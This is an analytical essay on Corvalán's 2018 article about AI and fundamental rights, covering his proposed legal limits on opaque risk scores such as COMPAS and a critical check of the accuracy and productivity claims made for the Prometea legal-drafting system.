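# Juan Gustavo Corvalán's 2018 article on artificial intelligence, rights and the Prometea system

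## What is the article, and why does it want the state to use AI?

Juan Gustavo Corvalán's *Inteligencia artificial* (2018) is a Spanish-language law article about how artificial intelligence could help or harm people's rights. Corvalán, an Argentine administrative lawyer, argues that the state should use AI to deliver what the law already guarantees, and that the law should keep some kinds of AI out of decisions about matters such as health and liberty. His main example is Prometea, a program that drafts legal documents in a public prosecutor's office in Buenos Aires. The subtitle calls it Latin America's first artificial intelligence at the service of justice.

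### The author, his office and the two versions

In 2017 Corvalán was a professor of administrative law (the law of public bodies and of people's dealings with them) at the University of Buenos Aires. He was also a judge in the city's administrative and tax courts, and was serving as Deputy Attorney General for administrative and tax matters before the city's highest court, the Tribunal Superior de Justicia. Prometea came out of the prosecution service where he was Deputy Attorney General, and he openly describes it as something "we" developed. The article is therefore partly a developer's account of his own system, and it contains no outside evaluation.

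Most of the prosecutor's work that concerns Prometea is outside criminal trials. When a case reaches the Tribunal Superior, the prosecutor writes a legal opinion (in Spanish, *dictamen*) advising the court how to decide it, but the court makes the judgment. Corvalán counts 912 such opinions from his office in 2016, excluding criminal matters, or between three and four every working day. They dealt with ordinary appeals, constitutional challenges and complaints about appeals that a lower court had refused to let through. Many files raise the same questions, for instance about housing, and the office kept model opinions for them.

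The *Revista de Investigações Constitucionais*, a constitutional law journal from the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, received the manuscript on 20 September 2017, accepted it on 13 December and published it in its January to April 2018 issue. Most of the text had already appeared in Argentina on 29 September, when the legal periodical *La Ley* published Corvalán's *La primera inteligencia artificial predictiva al servicio de la Justicia* (2017). The two versions are largely identical, except that the *La Ley* version makes stronger claims about Prometea.

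A note on the journal version's first page describes the article as a short sample from a forthcoming book on AI's impact on human beings, from a legal point of view. This explains why Corvalán often breaks off where an argument gets difficult, and why he leaves three of his central concepts (algorithmic dignity, identity and vulnerability) to later publications. He also did not update the text before it came out in 2018, so his account of AI dates from September 2017, and he still writes that the office will formally present Prometea "in November".

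### What he means by intelligence, and his two showcases

Corvalán takes his idea of intelligence from cognitive science. Definitions vary, he writes, but they all involve the capacity to process information to solve problems and reach goals. An algorithm is a precise set of instructions for calculating, solving problems or making decisions. AI rests on "intelligent" or learning algorithms, which look for patterns in large amounts of data. On these definitions, processing more data faster already comes close to being more intelligent. This leads him to call AI the revolution of revolutions, since people now generate more data than they can handle without machines.

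Corvalán defines a black box as a computational tool for which a person understands the inputs and results but not the procedure that connects them. He puts IBM's Watson and Apple's Siri in this class. He later rules out black boxes for decisions about fundamental rights, so it is a little awkward that Watson and Siri are also among his examples of what AI does well.

The first of Corvalán's two showcases is Google Translate as it stood in late 2016. Human raters scored translated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). From English to Spanish, the machine averaged 5.43, against 5.55 for what he describes as 500 expert human translators. He cites a news report in *MIT Technology Review* about Google's own paper, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). At some point between Google's paper and Corvalán's article, the number of sentences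 was mistaken for the number of translators. Google's researchers tested 500 sentences for each pair of languages. They do not give the number of translators, and they describe them as people fluent in both languages, with varying levels of proficiency. The 5.55 is the human score in the paper's first version. A revised version gives 5.504, which would have supported Corvalán's point more strongly.

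He also writes, incorrectly, that people rated the new system between 64% and 87% better than the old one. From English to Spanish, the average score rose from 4.885 to 5.428, or about 11%. The 87% is how much of the gap between the old system and human translators the new one closed.

Google's researchers warned that their test used isolated and fairly simple sentences, and left longer texts for future work. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk examined a claim that machine translation from Chinese to English had matched human translation. Raters preferred the human version more strongly when judging whole documents than when judging single sentences. The comparison of whole documents is more relevant to lawyers because that is what they work with.

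Watson, the other showcase, beat the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. Corvalán's account follows James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*. Watson could draw on 200 million pages of text, weighed many candidate answers at once, and used a separate component to estimate how confident it should be in its answer. Corvalán attributes the victory to volume and speed.

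The two cases, from 2011 and 2016, show that software could match or beat people on a narrow language task with a clear score. Neither involves courts or public offices, so Corvalán needs a separate legal and political argument for using AI there.

### From unequal development to an assistant for every citizen

Corvalán's argument starts from what he calls asymmetric development, the uneven spread of technology and state capacity between countries, provinces and people. By his account, the city of Buenos Aires had a fully digital administration and more than 58 sets of rules about it, while some Argentine provinces had not even begun to digitise. He also cites figures from Klaus Schwab's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* showing that 1.3 billion people worldwide had no electricity and 4 billion had no internet connection. Access within Argentina is still uneven. María Teresa García's bill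 in Congress, the Cámara de Diputados' *Ley de Declaración de los Servicios de Tecnologías de la Información* (2026), cites 2025 figures of more than 100 fixed internet connections per 100 households in the capital and fewer than 40 in provinces such as Formosa and Chaco.

Corvalán thinks a state should not put off AI even if some of its citizens lack water. Rights violations in the digital world occur alongside the older problems, so a state that postpones dealing with them ends up with more violations in total. He compares this to criminal law, where nobody would tell the authorities to ignore online fraud or the grooming of children until they had dealt with drug trafficking and armed robbery. He adds that citizens bear the burden of delay. When an administration moves from paper to electronic files, a person in Neuquén, in the south, saves as much time as a person in Salta, in the north.

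This is a good reply to anyone who wants the state to do nothing digital until it has met every basic need, but a weaker one to someone who asks how the state should spend limited money, because Corvalán doesn't compare costs. The state has to respond to online fraud somehow, but it can choose whether to offer an AI assistant. The example of Neuquén and Salta also works only if both provinces have electronic files, and by Corvalán's own account some provinces had not started adopting them.

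What he wants instead of waiting is "inclusive innovation": the state should press ahead with new technology and direct it towards the people who are missing out. The technical half of the idea comes from Tom Gruber, one of the creators of Siri, who gave a talk in 2008 under the title "Intelligence at the Interface". Corvalán describes four ways of using digital services, of which he considers the last the most efficient:

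- With hyperlinks, the user chooses the route and the technology joins the points.
- With a portal, the user chooses a channel and the technology delivers its content.
- With a search engine, the user says what to look for and the technology finds relevant content.
- With intelligence at the interface, the user states a need in ordinary language, by voice or in a chat, and the system connects the services that can meet it.

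The last of these, applied to government, would mean that people no longer need to know which office does what. They would ask for the public service they needed, as one asks a phone to call an emergency number, and the software would deal with the departments for them. Corvalán imagines voice assistants and chatbots for many official procedures. He also imagines an assistant through which patients could consult their digitised medical records, and adds in a footnote that robust data protection has to be in place first. He expects vulnerable people and people with disabilities to benefit most.

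This is easy to believe of people who cannot see a screen or use a keyboard, and it may be the article's most persuasive point, but the evidence is thin. Corvalán attributes the expectation to "our research" and describes no trial with such users. The people who talked to Prometea in 2017 were lawyers and staff in his own office, so their experience is weak evidence of how members of the public would fare. A chatbot also cannot help people without an internet connection, and his argument began with them.

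### Does technology that serves rights become a right?

One of the article's opening questions is whether one can speak of a right of access to AI. Corvalán answers in two sentences. He says the article has no room to discuss these matters further, then writes that such technology becomes a right itself when it serves rights, especially given Argentina's Law 27.078 of December 2014, known as *Argentina Digital*.

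The statute does use the language of rights. Article 1, in the Cámara de Diputados' text of the *Ley Argentina Digital* (2014), declares the development of information and communication technologies (ICT) to be of public interest. It aims to give all inhabitants access to information and communication services on socially and geographically fair terms. Article 2 states the purpose of guaranteeing "the human right to communications and telecommunications". Neither article mentions AI, and the rest of the law, as far as later decrees recite it, concerns licensed operators, networks, telephone service and prices.

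Even the right that the law does name, a human right to communications, is vague. A 2015 commentary on the new statute in Pensamiento Civil complained that it does not define the right's scope or content. This leaves room for a generous reading, but it also makes the right a poor basis for deriving a further one.

Corvalán only hints at a better argument. Lawyers sometimes protect a means because people cannot exercise a right without it. Lescano, in *La ley 27.078 "Argentina Digital"*, describes ICT services as tools for exercising human rights. García's Cámara de Diputados bill cites Costa Rica's constitutional chamber, which held in 2010 that internet access is a fundamental right because it is an indispensable vehicle for free expression and communication. In 2017 an Argentine could still deal with the state through a counter, a form or a website, so for most people an AI assistant was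 convenient rather than indispensable. For someone whose disability rules out those routes, a voice interface might be the only way in, and a claim to it looks reasonable. But that claim would rest on equality and on the right to the underlying service, and any tool that gave them access would satisfy it, with or without AI.

Corvalán also does not say what the right would contain, who could sue whom, or what a court should order if a province had no such system. His two sentences support at most a policy goal.

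The law has changed several times since 2014, though not in the parts he relied on. Its strongest provision, Article 15, made ICT an essential and strategic public service. President Macri's government repealed it by decree in December 2015, so it was not in force when Corvalán wrote. President Fernández's government restored it in August 2020, and President Milei's government repealed it again in April 2024 with the Boletín Oficial's *Decreto 302/2024* (2024). That decree also lets operators set their own prices, but it leaves Articles 1 and 2 unchanged. García's 2026 bill would restore Article 15. The law therefore still declares a human right to communications, but with less public regulation to support it than in 2014, and none of these changes adds AI to the law.

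### The luminous side, the dark side and loss of control

Corvalán divides his subject into a "luminous side" and a "dark side" of AI. The luminous side is his case for the state using AI, as a technology that makes rights effective and changes how public bodies deal with citizens. When he first introduces the dark side, he starts with existential risk, which he explains as the possibility that human beings lose control over AI systems. He writes that it is important to stress this risk, but in the next sentence he sets it aside as an extremely complex question for the medium and long term and turns to the short term.

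Corvalán returns to it once, when he quotes the Asilomar principles, AI guidelines that the Future of Life Institute published in 2017. He reports that more than 2,500 experts, including Stephen Hawking, had backed them. The principle he quotes calls for planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact of AI's risks, especially catastrophic and existential ones. His quotation continues with a demand for strict safety and control measures, which seems to be the end of a separate principle on AI systems that improve or copy themselves.

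The quotation is hard to reconcile with his decision to move on. If effort should be proportionate to expected impact, a long horizon alone doesn't justify moving on, and he estimates neither the impact nor the timing. His reading also gave him a reason to stay with the subject. Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, from which he takes much of his technical material, is a book-length warning about this loss of control, but Corvalán uses it for Watson, black boxes and neural networks and doesn't discuss its main thesis. Still, he was a lawyer writing in 2017 about software that filled in model opinions, so other dangers understandably looked closer.

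The concern does affect his legal proposals. One of his conditions for using AI where fundamental rights are at stake is a dependable "off button" or some other safe means of containment. His conclusion raises a different long-term worry, that automation might erode the diversity, randomness and imperfection he considers characteristic of human beings, and he suggests that the law may one day have to protect them as a fundamental right. But most of what he writes about the dark side of AI concerns systems already in use in 2017, and he insists on the difference between software that recommends a song and software that helps decide whether a prisoner goes free.

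## What legal limits does the article set on AI that affects rights?

Corvalán grounds his limits on AI in human dignity. He reads the international human rights treaties as obliging states to make rights effective in practice, with special care for equality, minorities and the weakest. He concedes in a footnote, following the philosopher Charles Beitz, that no single foundation for human rights is plausible, but he still relies on dignity. He derives a "digital dignity" from human dignity, and then derives three new categories from that: algorithmic dignity, algorithmic identity and algorithmic vulnerability.

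Corvalán names the three but does not define them, although the abstract of his *La Ley* version puts them at the centre of the argument. His legal principles therefore cannot depend on them. Mostly they do not need to, because he takes the principles' content from older fields such as environmental law, data protection and quality control.

Nearly all of these principles are proposals for future regulation. The exception is parole, where Corvalán uses an American example to argue that Argentine law already forbids a certain kind of AI.

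### COMPAS and the dispute about race

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that estimates whether a person will commit another crime. It uses 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records, and scores each person from 1 to 10 relative to a comparison group. According to Corvalán, a 4 means that 60% of the group looks riskier than that person.

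His figures come from *Machine Bias*, a May 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica. Its reporters obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, for over 7,000 people arrested in 2013 or 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Only 20% of the people marked as likely to commit a violent crime did so. For all crimes, including minor ones such as driving with an expired licence, the figure was 61%.

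The errors also differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of black defendants had a higher-risk label, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. After the reporters adjusted for criminal history, later offences, age and gender, black defendants were still 77% more likely to get a higher score for future violent crime and 45% more likely to get one for future crime of any kind.

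Corvalán gives Northpointe's objection one sentence in a footnote, where he mentions alleged technical errors, but it deserved more room. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe argues that the comparison ignored the different rates at which black and white defendants reoffended, and that the scores were equally accurate for both. ProPublica agreed with part of this, reporting that about 60% of the higher-risk labels were right in each group.

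Both sides can be right. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 people reoffend in one group of 100 and 30 in another. A program flags 50 people in the first group as likely to reoffend and is right about 30 of them. In the second group, it flags 25 and is right about 15. Its flags are correct 60% of the time in both groups, but it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people who did not reoffend in the first group (40%) and 10 of the 70 in the second (14%). When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot equalise all of these measures at once. Corvalán's ban on discrimination does not specify which measures must be equal, as a legal ban needs to.

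The 77% and 45% figures are less certain than Corvalán could have known. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, noticed that ProPublica's calculation assumed scores change linearly with age, as the company's documentation suggests. They plotted the Broward scores against age and found that the lowest scores at each age formed a curve. After subtracting this curve, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. Their reconstruction is partial, and they could not confirm it without the company's data. They blame the confusion on the secrecy of the formula, which outsiders had to guess.

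Corvalán also writes that some American prediction tools use source code that takes race and gender into account. For COMPAS, he is right about gender and, as far as the evidence goes, wrong about race. ProPublica reported, "Race is not one of the questions." Eric Loomis, a defendant, later alleged in a petition to the US Supreme Court that COMPAS considers both, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, but he could not see the formula.

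Race can still affect a score indirectly. Tim Brennan, a founder of Northpointe, told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out reduces accuracy. Such items are much harder to deal with than a line of code that a programmer could delete.

### What the Wisconsin court decided

Corvalán cites *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) for the complaint that COMPAS misused gender, but doesn't mention that the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales, and the sentencing judge mentioned the scores when refusing probation.

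Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because he could not check a secret formula and the scores described groups instead of him. The court answered that he could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his record and dispute the result. It added that a judge could weigh a group-based score alongside other evidence about the individual. The court also held that because men reoffend more often, a tool that ignores gender will misjudge both sexes. It noted that Loomis had not brought a claim under the equal protection clause, where the argument would have been stronger.

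Under the approval, judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that some studies suggest racial disparities and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

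Corvalán's footnote cites some of the paragraphs with these restrictions, so he presumably knew the ruling well. Leaving out the result matters because *Loomis* is the obvious counterexample to his position. A state's highest court examined a secret reoffending score and chose to regulate it. Argentine courts are not bound by that decision, but a reader of the article would think the case supported his position.

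### The judge who will not explain

Corvalán argues by analogy. Two people go to court over a debt of 20,000 pesos. The judge rules that nothing is owed, and his only explanation is that he analysed various factors. He does not say how he weighed them. Argentine lawyers would call this an arbitrary judgment, and a higher court could set it aside. Corvalán argues that a program has the same defect if it helps a judge decide on parole without explaining how it weighs factors, and that Argentina's constitution and human rights treaties therefore prohibit it. In his view, such programs must be able to show, in language people understand, which factors they use and how they weigh them. He cites no article or precedent for the ban. He acknowledges that legal systems differ on the duty to give reasons, since juries in the English-speaking world need not give any.

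When a program's score affects a judge's decision, part of the reason for that decision stays hidden, even if the program only advises. In *Loomis*, the trial judge said he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. That defence works only when the score makes no difference, and then there is little point in having it.

ProPublica found a case of that kind, and Corvalán's analogy fits it very well. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. The judge saw Zilly's COMPAS scores, called them "about as bad as it could be", and sentenced him to two years in state prison. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that without COMPAS.

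Corvalán's limit also goes further than the American ruling. The Wisconsin court requires a warning that COMPAS was developed for corrections officials deciding on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing. Corvalán would therefore forbid a use for which the company designed the tool.

He goes too far, though, when he concludes that AI cannot be applied "today" in such fields. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin and colleagues describe it as the product of long sociological research, and its documentation presents the score as a weighted sum, which anyone could follow if the company published the weights. They also point to studies in which simple open models based on age and past crimes, some short enough for a judge to memorise, predicted reoffending as well as black boxes did. Such a model would meet the demand for an explanation, so the justice system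 might lose very little from the ban on secret scores.

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) treats ProPublica's findings on bias as unconfirmed, but still counts the affair as proof that secret tools may deny defendants due process and prevent outsiders from verifying the inputs or performance. Corvalán's case against secrecy therefore does not depend on his evidence about race.

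### From precaution to access

The principles begin with prevention and precaution. Prevention deals with risks that someone has verified, and precaution with potential ones, as in environmental law. Corvalán ties precaution to a lack of scientific certainty that risks are absent. Nobody ever has that certainty about a technology, so the real work falls to four conditions. Where health, liberty, equality or security is at stake, he would forbid an AI system if:

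- its source code is closed, or it is a black box;
- nobody can trace how the algorithm reached its result;
- nobody can guarantee an off button or another safe means of containment;
- it turns out, at any stage of design, development or use, to rest on distinctions that violate equality.

He doesn't say whether one of these is enough. It has to be, since otherwise an openly racist program with published code would pass.

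Algorithmic self-determination is the vaguest of the principles. People increasingly get the information they base their choices on through AI, so Corvalán wants states to protect people's right to choose, to know and to control information about themselves. In practice, he asks officials and companies to follow familiar data protection rules by collecting personal data only where necessary, for a stated purpose and in proportion to it. He gives no example of a breach.

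Transparency means that people can obtain an "understandable explanation" of the criteria behind a conclusion. Traceability is more demanding, because it requires a step-by-step explanation of the system's technical operations. Corvalán takes his definition of traceability from an international quality standard, ISO 8402, which describes it as the ability to follow an item's history through recorded information. This definition is weaker than what he wants, because an engineer can log every multiplication inside a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting many numerical connections) without knowing why it gave a particular answer.

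For systems that affect fundamental rights, Corvalán adds a procedure of verification, validation and evaluation, which he takes from a Spanish textbook on AI. He explains only verification, in which experts check that the design is consistent, complete, correct and free of redundancy, and where possible work through the process themselves to find discrepancies. These checks suit a program made of written rules, which may contradict each other or fail to cover a case. It is much less clear what the checks would mean for a neural network, which has no written rules to inspect.

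Corvalán's best idea is the impartiality of the validator. The people who design, train or develop an algorithm may not take part in validating it, and the law should require public authorities to take part. He limits this to systems that affect life, security, liberty and health. ProPublica's article contains good evidence for this principle, which Corvalán doesn't use. In 2013 the researchers Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh examined 19 American risk tools and found that most had only one or two validation studies, often by the tool's own developers. New York began using COMPAS in a pilot in 2001 and published its first comprehensive statistical evaluation in 2012. Corvalán doesn't say who should check software that public authorities build themselves.

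Maximum access requires the state and other public bodies that design or use AI, directly or through a contractor, to give the fullest possible access to how it processes information. A footnote extends the duty to private parties that receive public money or serve public purposes, so it would plausibly cover a company that sells risk scores to a prison service.

Finally, Corvalán bans algorithmic discrimination on the grounds listed in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. These include sex and economic position, which both raise problems for COMPAS. Its questionnaire asks how hard it is for the person to find a job above the minimum wage, which Rudin and colleagues regard as a direct proxy for socioeconomic status. Under Corvalán's list, this is a clearer problem than race. His ban is harder to defend for sex, because if the Wisconsin court was right about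 the statistics, a program that ignored sex would overstate the danger from women, and a strict ban would leave them worse off.

### Neural networks in the clinic

Corvalán forbids black boxes where health is at stake, and he says that neural networks often remain untraceable even when the developer opens the code. Together, these statements would rule out neural networks in medical diagnosis, so a network that reads X-rays would be unlawful however accurate it was. Yet his solution to the black box problem is to have outsiders validate the system, above all where life and health are involved, and this would be pointless if such systems were banned.

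A generous reader could reconcile the two. Corvalán says traceability applies "as a rule", which leaves room for exceptions, and an understandable account of the main criteria might be enough. But he doesn't say what would justify an exception.

In December 2026, it was still not possible to explain the most advanced models fully, step by step. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic have shifted their focus from fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks to nearer-term safety work, and that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

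Corvalán compares AI regulation with the law on medicines to argue that regulators must know how a thing works. But regulators approve drugs on the results of trials even when nobody fully understands the mechanism. The same approach seems right for diagnosis, where later tests can often show whether the program was correct. The ban on black boxes is much more convincing for parole. If a court keeps a man in prison because of a score, nobody finds out whether he would have reoffended outside, and he is entitled to contest the reasons for holding him.

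### Trade secrets and a clause about speech

Corvalán accepts trade secrets for online sales and advertising, but argues that a company may not use them to avoid disclosing how its system works when human dignity is at stake. He bases this on Article 13(2)(a) of the American Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits prior censorship but lets states impose liability afterwards, by an express law, where necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others.

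That clause concerns punishing people for what they have said, so it doesn't directly cover a company that refuses to disclose a trade secret. At most, one can argue by analogy that if even free expression gives way to other people's rights, a commercial secret should too. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't give defendants a right to see source code. Corvalán also cites Article 52 of Argentina's Civil and Commercial Code, which lets people claim prevention and compensation for injuries to their dignity. This is more relevant, though it is still a remedy for harm and not a rule about disclosure.

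Corvalán could have relied on stronger provisions. The first paragraph of the same Article 13 protects the freedom to seek and receive information, and Article 8 guarantees a fair hearing, including adequate means to prepare a defence. His own principle of maximum access would address the problem even more directly, because the state could refuse to buy any system whose workings it isn't allowed to disclose. He also doesn't consider confidential inspection. An independent validator could examine the code without publishing it, which would protect the company from competitors and catch some errors, but the prisoner would still have no explanation.

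### How much human involvement is enough?

In his conclusion, Corvalán asks how much human intervention is necessary for an AI system's result to be legitimate and respect rights, but he leaves the question open. The Wisconsin court had already given a partial answer by requiring judges to have independent reasons for their decisions. It also quoted guidance from the state's corrections department, which expects staff to disagree with a risk score in about 10% of cases. Such a figure at least makes it possible to check whether staff ever overrule the system. Zilly had a human judge throughout, but this did not help him much at first. Effective human intervention seems to depend on whether the person in charge has the information and authority to reject the result. Corvalán's demand for explanations would supply the information.

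Corvalán ends with a right to human diversity, randomness and imperfection, which he thinks could become the cornerstone of the age of AI, but he doesn't say who would owe what to whom. The right makes more sense as a protection for the people being judged than as a defence of human decision-makers, because randomness in judges means that similar prisoners get different treatment, and the Wisconsin court defended risk scores partly as a remedy for decisions by intuition. The people being judged may turn out differently from others with the same record. Zilly told ProPublica, "I just believe people do change," and complained that his score took no account of his having become a Christian and trying to give up drugs.

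## What did the article claim about Prometea, and what does later evidence show?

Corvalán left open how much human involvement an AI system needs. But in his own office in 2017, a member of staff opened the paper file before starting Prometea, and the team checked the draft before it went to the prosecutor for signature.

### A template that talks

In Corvalán's description, the user and the program had a conversation between those two steps. The user greeted the program, by voice through a phone or in a chat window, and gave it the case number. Prometea copied the case title from the Tribunal Superior's website. The user named the topic, such as housing, and the program opened the office's model opinion for it. It then asked questions, filled the gaps with the answers and fetched the relevant laws and decrees. It also warned the user if a deadline had passed or a formal requirement was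 missing. The user could then tell it to print the draft or email it for correction, all without touching a keyboard.

This could save a lot of typing in an office with many similar cases, but it required little legal judgement from the program, because the user decided what the case was about. In *When Does Automation in Government Thrive or Flounder?*, a 2024 study for the Inter-American Development Bank, Estevez, Janowski and Roseth call software that applies rules written by people "rule-based automation". The 2017 assistant seems to fit that description.

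Corvalán calls the project experimental. He hopes that by the end of 2017 Prometea will handle more than half of the files that reach his office. He gives no accuracy figure and says only that a predictive model will "probably" be working by November.

### The stronger claims in *La Ley*

In the *La Ley* version, Corvalán writes that the predictive model already exists. The user enters the number of a file that nobody has analysed. Prometea finds the case title, links it to the main proceedings and retrieves the judgments of the two lower courts from the city judiciary's website. It compares them with more than 1,400 of the office's opinions from 2016 and 2017, and proposes a model opinion. Corvalán adds that the same method could produce a judgment.

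The two versions may differ mainly because of timing. Corvalán describes the model as only a few days old, and the Brazilian journal already had its manuscript when the *La Ley* version appeared.

Corvalán offers little evidence for the predictive model. He calls its accuracy astonishing but gives no number, and his one example is a file that a colleague had sorted under the wrong topic and for which Prometea suggested the right one. He also reports tests on more than 40 files in which Prometea was 200% to 288% more efficient, depending on the template. If efficiency means opinions per hour, that is three to almost four times the output. These gains seem to come from the assistant, since he expects them to grow once the predictive model is fully running. He doesn't say how he timed the work or who wrote the opinions he compared it with.

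### Was it the first?

The journal article's subtitle calls Prometea Latin America's first AI at the service of justice, but whether it was first depends on what counts as AI. In a footnote, Corvalán thanks the criminal lawyer Daniel Pastor, whose team had created software that calculates time limits for prosecuting crimes. *Inteligencia artificial en el sistema judicial argentino*, a working paper by Böhmer, Guillen and Zamarreño (2026) from the Argentine think tank CIPPEC, describes rule-based systems as the first form of modern AI. By that broad definition, Pastor's calculator has a good claim to have come first. If AI must learn from data, the assistant in the article probably doesn't qualify, and the subtitle's claim then depends on a predictive model that Corvalán treats as unfinished.

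In the body of the article, Corvalán makes the more careful claim that Prometea is the region's first legal AI to combine a voice assistant with drafting a complete opinion. This could well be true, although he cites no survey of other countries.

The title in *La Ley* goes further, calling Prometea the first predictive AI at the service of justice without limiting the claim to Latin America. The same text discusses COMPAS, which American courts were already using and which Corvalán describes as predictive AI. He may have meant that no earlier program predicted the right opinion for a case file, but the title makes a broader claim.

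### Where the 96% comes from

The best-known claim about Prometea is that it predicts the solution to a case in under 20 seconds with 96% success. Neither of the 2017 texts contains this claim. It appears in *PROMETEA* (Corvalán, 2020), an English-language paper in the *International Journal of Digital and Data Law*, but Corvalán cites no study for it.

According to the paper, the team began with more than 2,400 judgments and 1,400 of the office's opinions, and grouped the decisions by topic and subtopic. Lawyers and programmers then looked for "keywords", strings of characters that tend to appear in one group of cases. When a user enters a case number, Prometea finds the lower courts' judgments among more than 300,000 documents online and matches them with past cases. It then proposes what the office proposed in the matching cases.

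"Prediction" here means finding the closest earlier case and copying its solution. This is a sensible way to treat like cases alike, but it would repeat any mistakes in the old opinions, and it has nothing to copy when no earlier case is similar.

Corvalán doesn't say how many cases the 96% figure is based on, whether those cases were in Prometea's training data, or what counted as a success. Success might mean that the prosecutors accepted the proposed opinion, or that the court later decided the same way. These are very different results, since the prosecutor only advises the court. Later writers have tended to choose the second, more impressive reading. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Argentina* (2025) credits Prometea with predicting "case outcomes" at 96%, and the Inter-American Law Review's *Prometea* describes it as predicting court rulings. Cohen (2024), in *ChatGPT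 enters Buenos Aires courts in legal tech push*, and Böhmer and colleagues give 90%, and neither explains the difference.

### The traffic accident test

The same paper describes one application in enough detail to check. In August 2019, a civil jurisdiction in Buenos Aires Province, which is separate from the city, began using Prometea on claims for compensation after traffic accidents. Such claims often depend on whether the defendant's conduct caused the damage. If the accident was the victim's own fault, for example, the causal link is broken and the victim can lose the compensation.

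Corvalán reports that the team ran Prometea on 18 randomly chosen files and that it got 17 right in four minutes, a success rate of 94.4%. He counts as correct two files that the program flagged for human control because they were not about traffic accidents. Of the 16 accident cases, Prometea got 15 right, and in all 15 it answered that the link was unbroken.

A rule that always answered "unbroken" would have got the same 15 cases right. The remaining case is ambiguous because the published result reads only "causal link". If Prometea wrongly found a break, the rule would have scored 16 out of 16. If Prometea missed a real break, the rule would have missed it too. The rule therefore does at least as well on the accident cases. Prometea's only advantage is that it spotted the two stray files, which a search for a few words might also have done. The trial contains no example of Prometea correctly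 finding a broken link, the finding that could deprive a victim of compensation.

The sample was also unusually easy. In Corvalán's survey, the link held in 70.9% of the province's cases. At that rate, a random sample of 16 cases would have only about a 3% chance of including 15 or more in which the link held.

The paper reports three larger tests and gives enough information to compare them with the same simple rule. The right-hand column assumes that the link held as often in the test cases as in Corvalán's surveys.

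| Test | Prometea correct | Always answering "unbroken" |
|---|---|---|
| First test, on all the judgments collected | 81.4% | about 84.8% |
| 86 cases, after refining the keywords | 96.5% | about 70.9% |
| The 16 accident files | 15 of 16 | 15 or 16 of 16 |
| 258 judgments from the City of Buenos Aires | 73.3% | about 90.7% |

The 86 cases are the best evidence for Prometea. It got 83 of them right, while the simple rule would have got about 61. But Corvalán doesn't say whether the team kept these cases apart from the ones it used to refine the keywords. If it didn't, Prometea was tested partly on cases it had been adjusted to fit, which could have inflated its score.

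The result from the city suggests that this worry is real. Prometea got about 189 of 258 judgments right there (73.3%), while the simple rule would have got about 234. A likely explanation is that the keywords fitted the phrasing of particular courts. Corvalán calls the 73.3% very positive because Prometea had not trained on judgments from the city, but he writes elsewhere in the paper that the training material came mainly from the province and the city. His conclusion also credits the city with the 94.4%, which came from the 18 files in the province.

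Calling any of this prediction is also problematic. The team gave Prometea judgments that a first-instance judge had already signed, and such a judgment would normally state whether the link was broken. Prometea was therefore sorting decisions by their content. This can help an appeal court compare a judgment with its own past rulings, but it is much easier than working out from the evidence who caused a crash.

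### How much faster?

The most common productivity figures are that Prometea cut the time for cases requiring trial from 167 days to 38, and raised the number of cases the office could process from about 130 a month to 490. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice gives both. Böhmer and colleagues repeat the increase in monthly cases, attributing it to "reported data". They add that between 2017 and 2020 the office used Prometea in 658 cases on housing, labour disputes and the rights of people with disabilities.

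The figure of 490 a month looks more like an estimate of what the office could do if enough suitable cases came in than its actual output, because at that rate 658 cases would take only about six weeks. The baseline of 130 a month is also odd. The office issued 912 non-criminal opinions in 2016, or 76 a month, though the higher number may include other kinds of file.

Some of Corvalán's figures look like estimates of this kind. He writes that Prometea allows the office to prepare 1,000 housing opinions in 45 days instead of 174, but in 2016 the office issued fewer than 1,000 non-criminal opinions on all topics. The gain is 287%, almost exactly the upper figure from the 2017 tests on about 40 files, so he may have scaled up a small timing test. The fall from 167 days to 38 could be a similar calculation. If so, it measures how long staff spend drafting a large batch, not how long a person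 waits for a case to end.

Prometea also appears to have fallen short of the hope that it would handle more than half of the files. At the 2016 pace, the office would have written over 2,700 non-criminal opinions in three years, and the 658 cases would be less than a quarter of them. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice nevertheless reports that Prometea automates around half of the prosecutors' ordinary workload. It also reports that the program has "so far" generated 33 suggested rulings, all approved, with 84 cases pending. Best Practice AI, a website that collects AI case studies, gives the same numbers in an undated entry. These numbers must be old if the program had worked on 658 cases by 2020.

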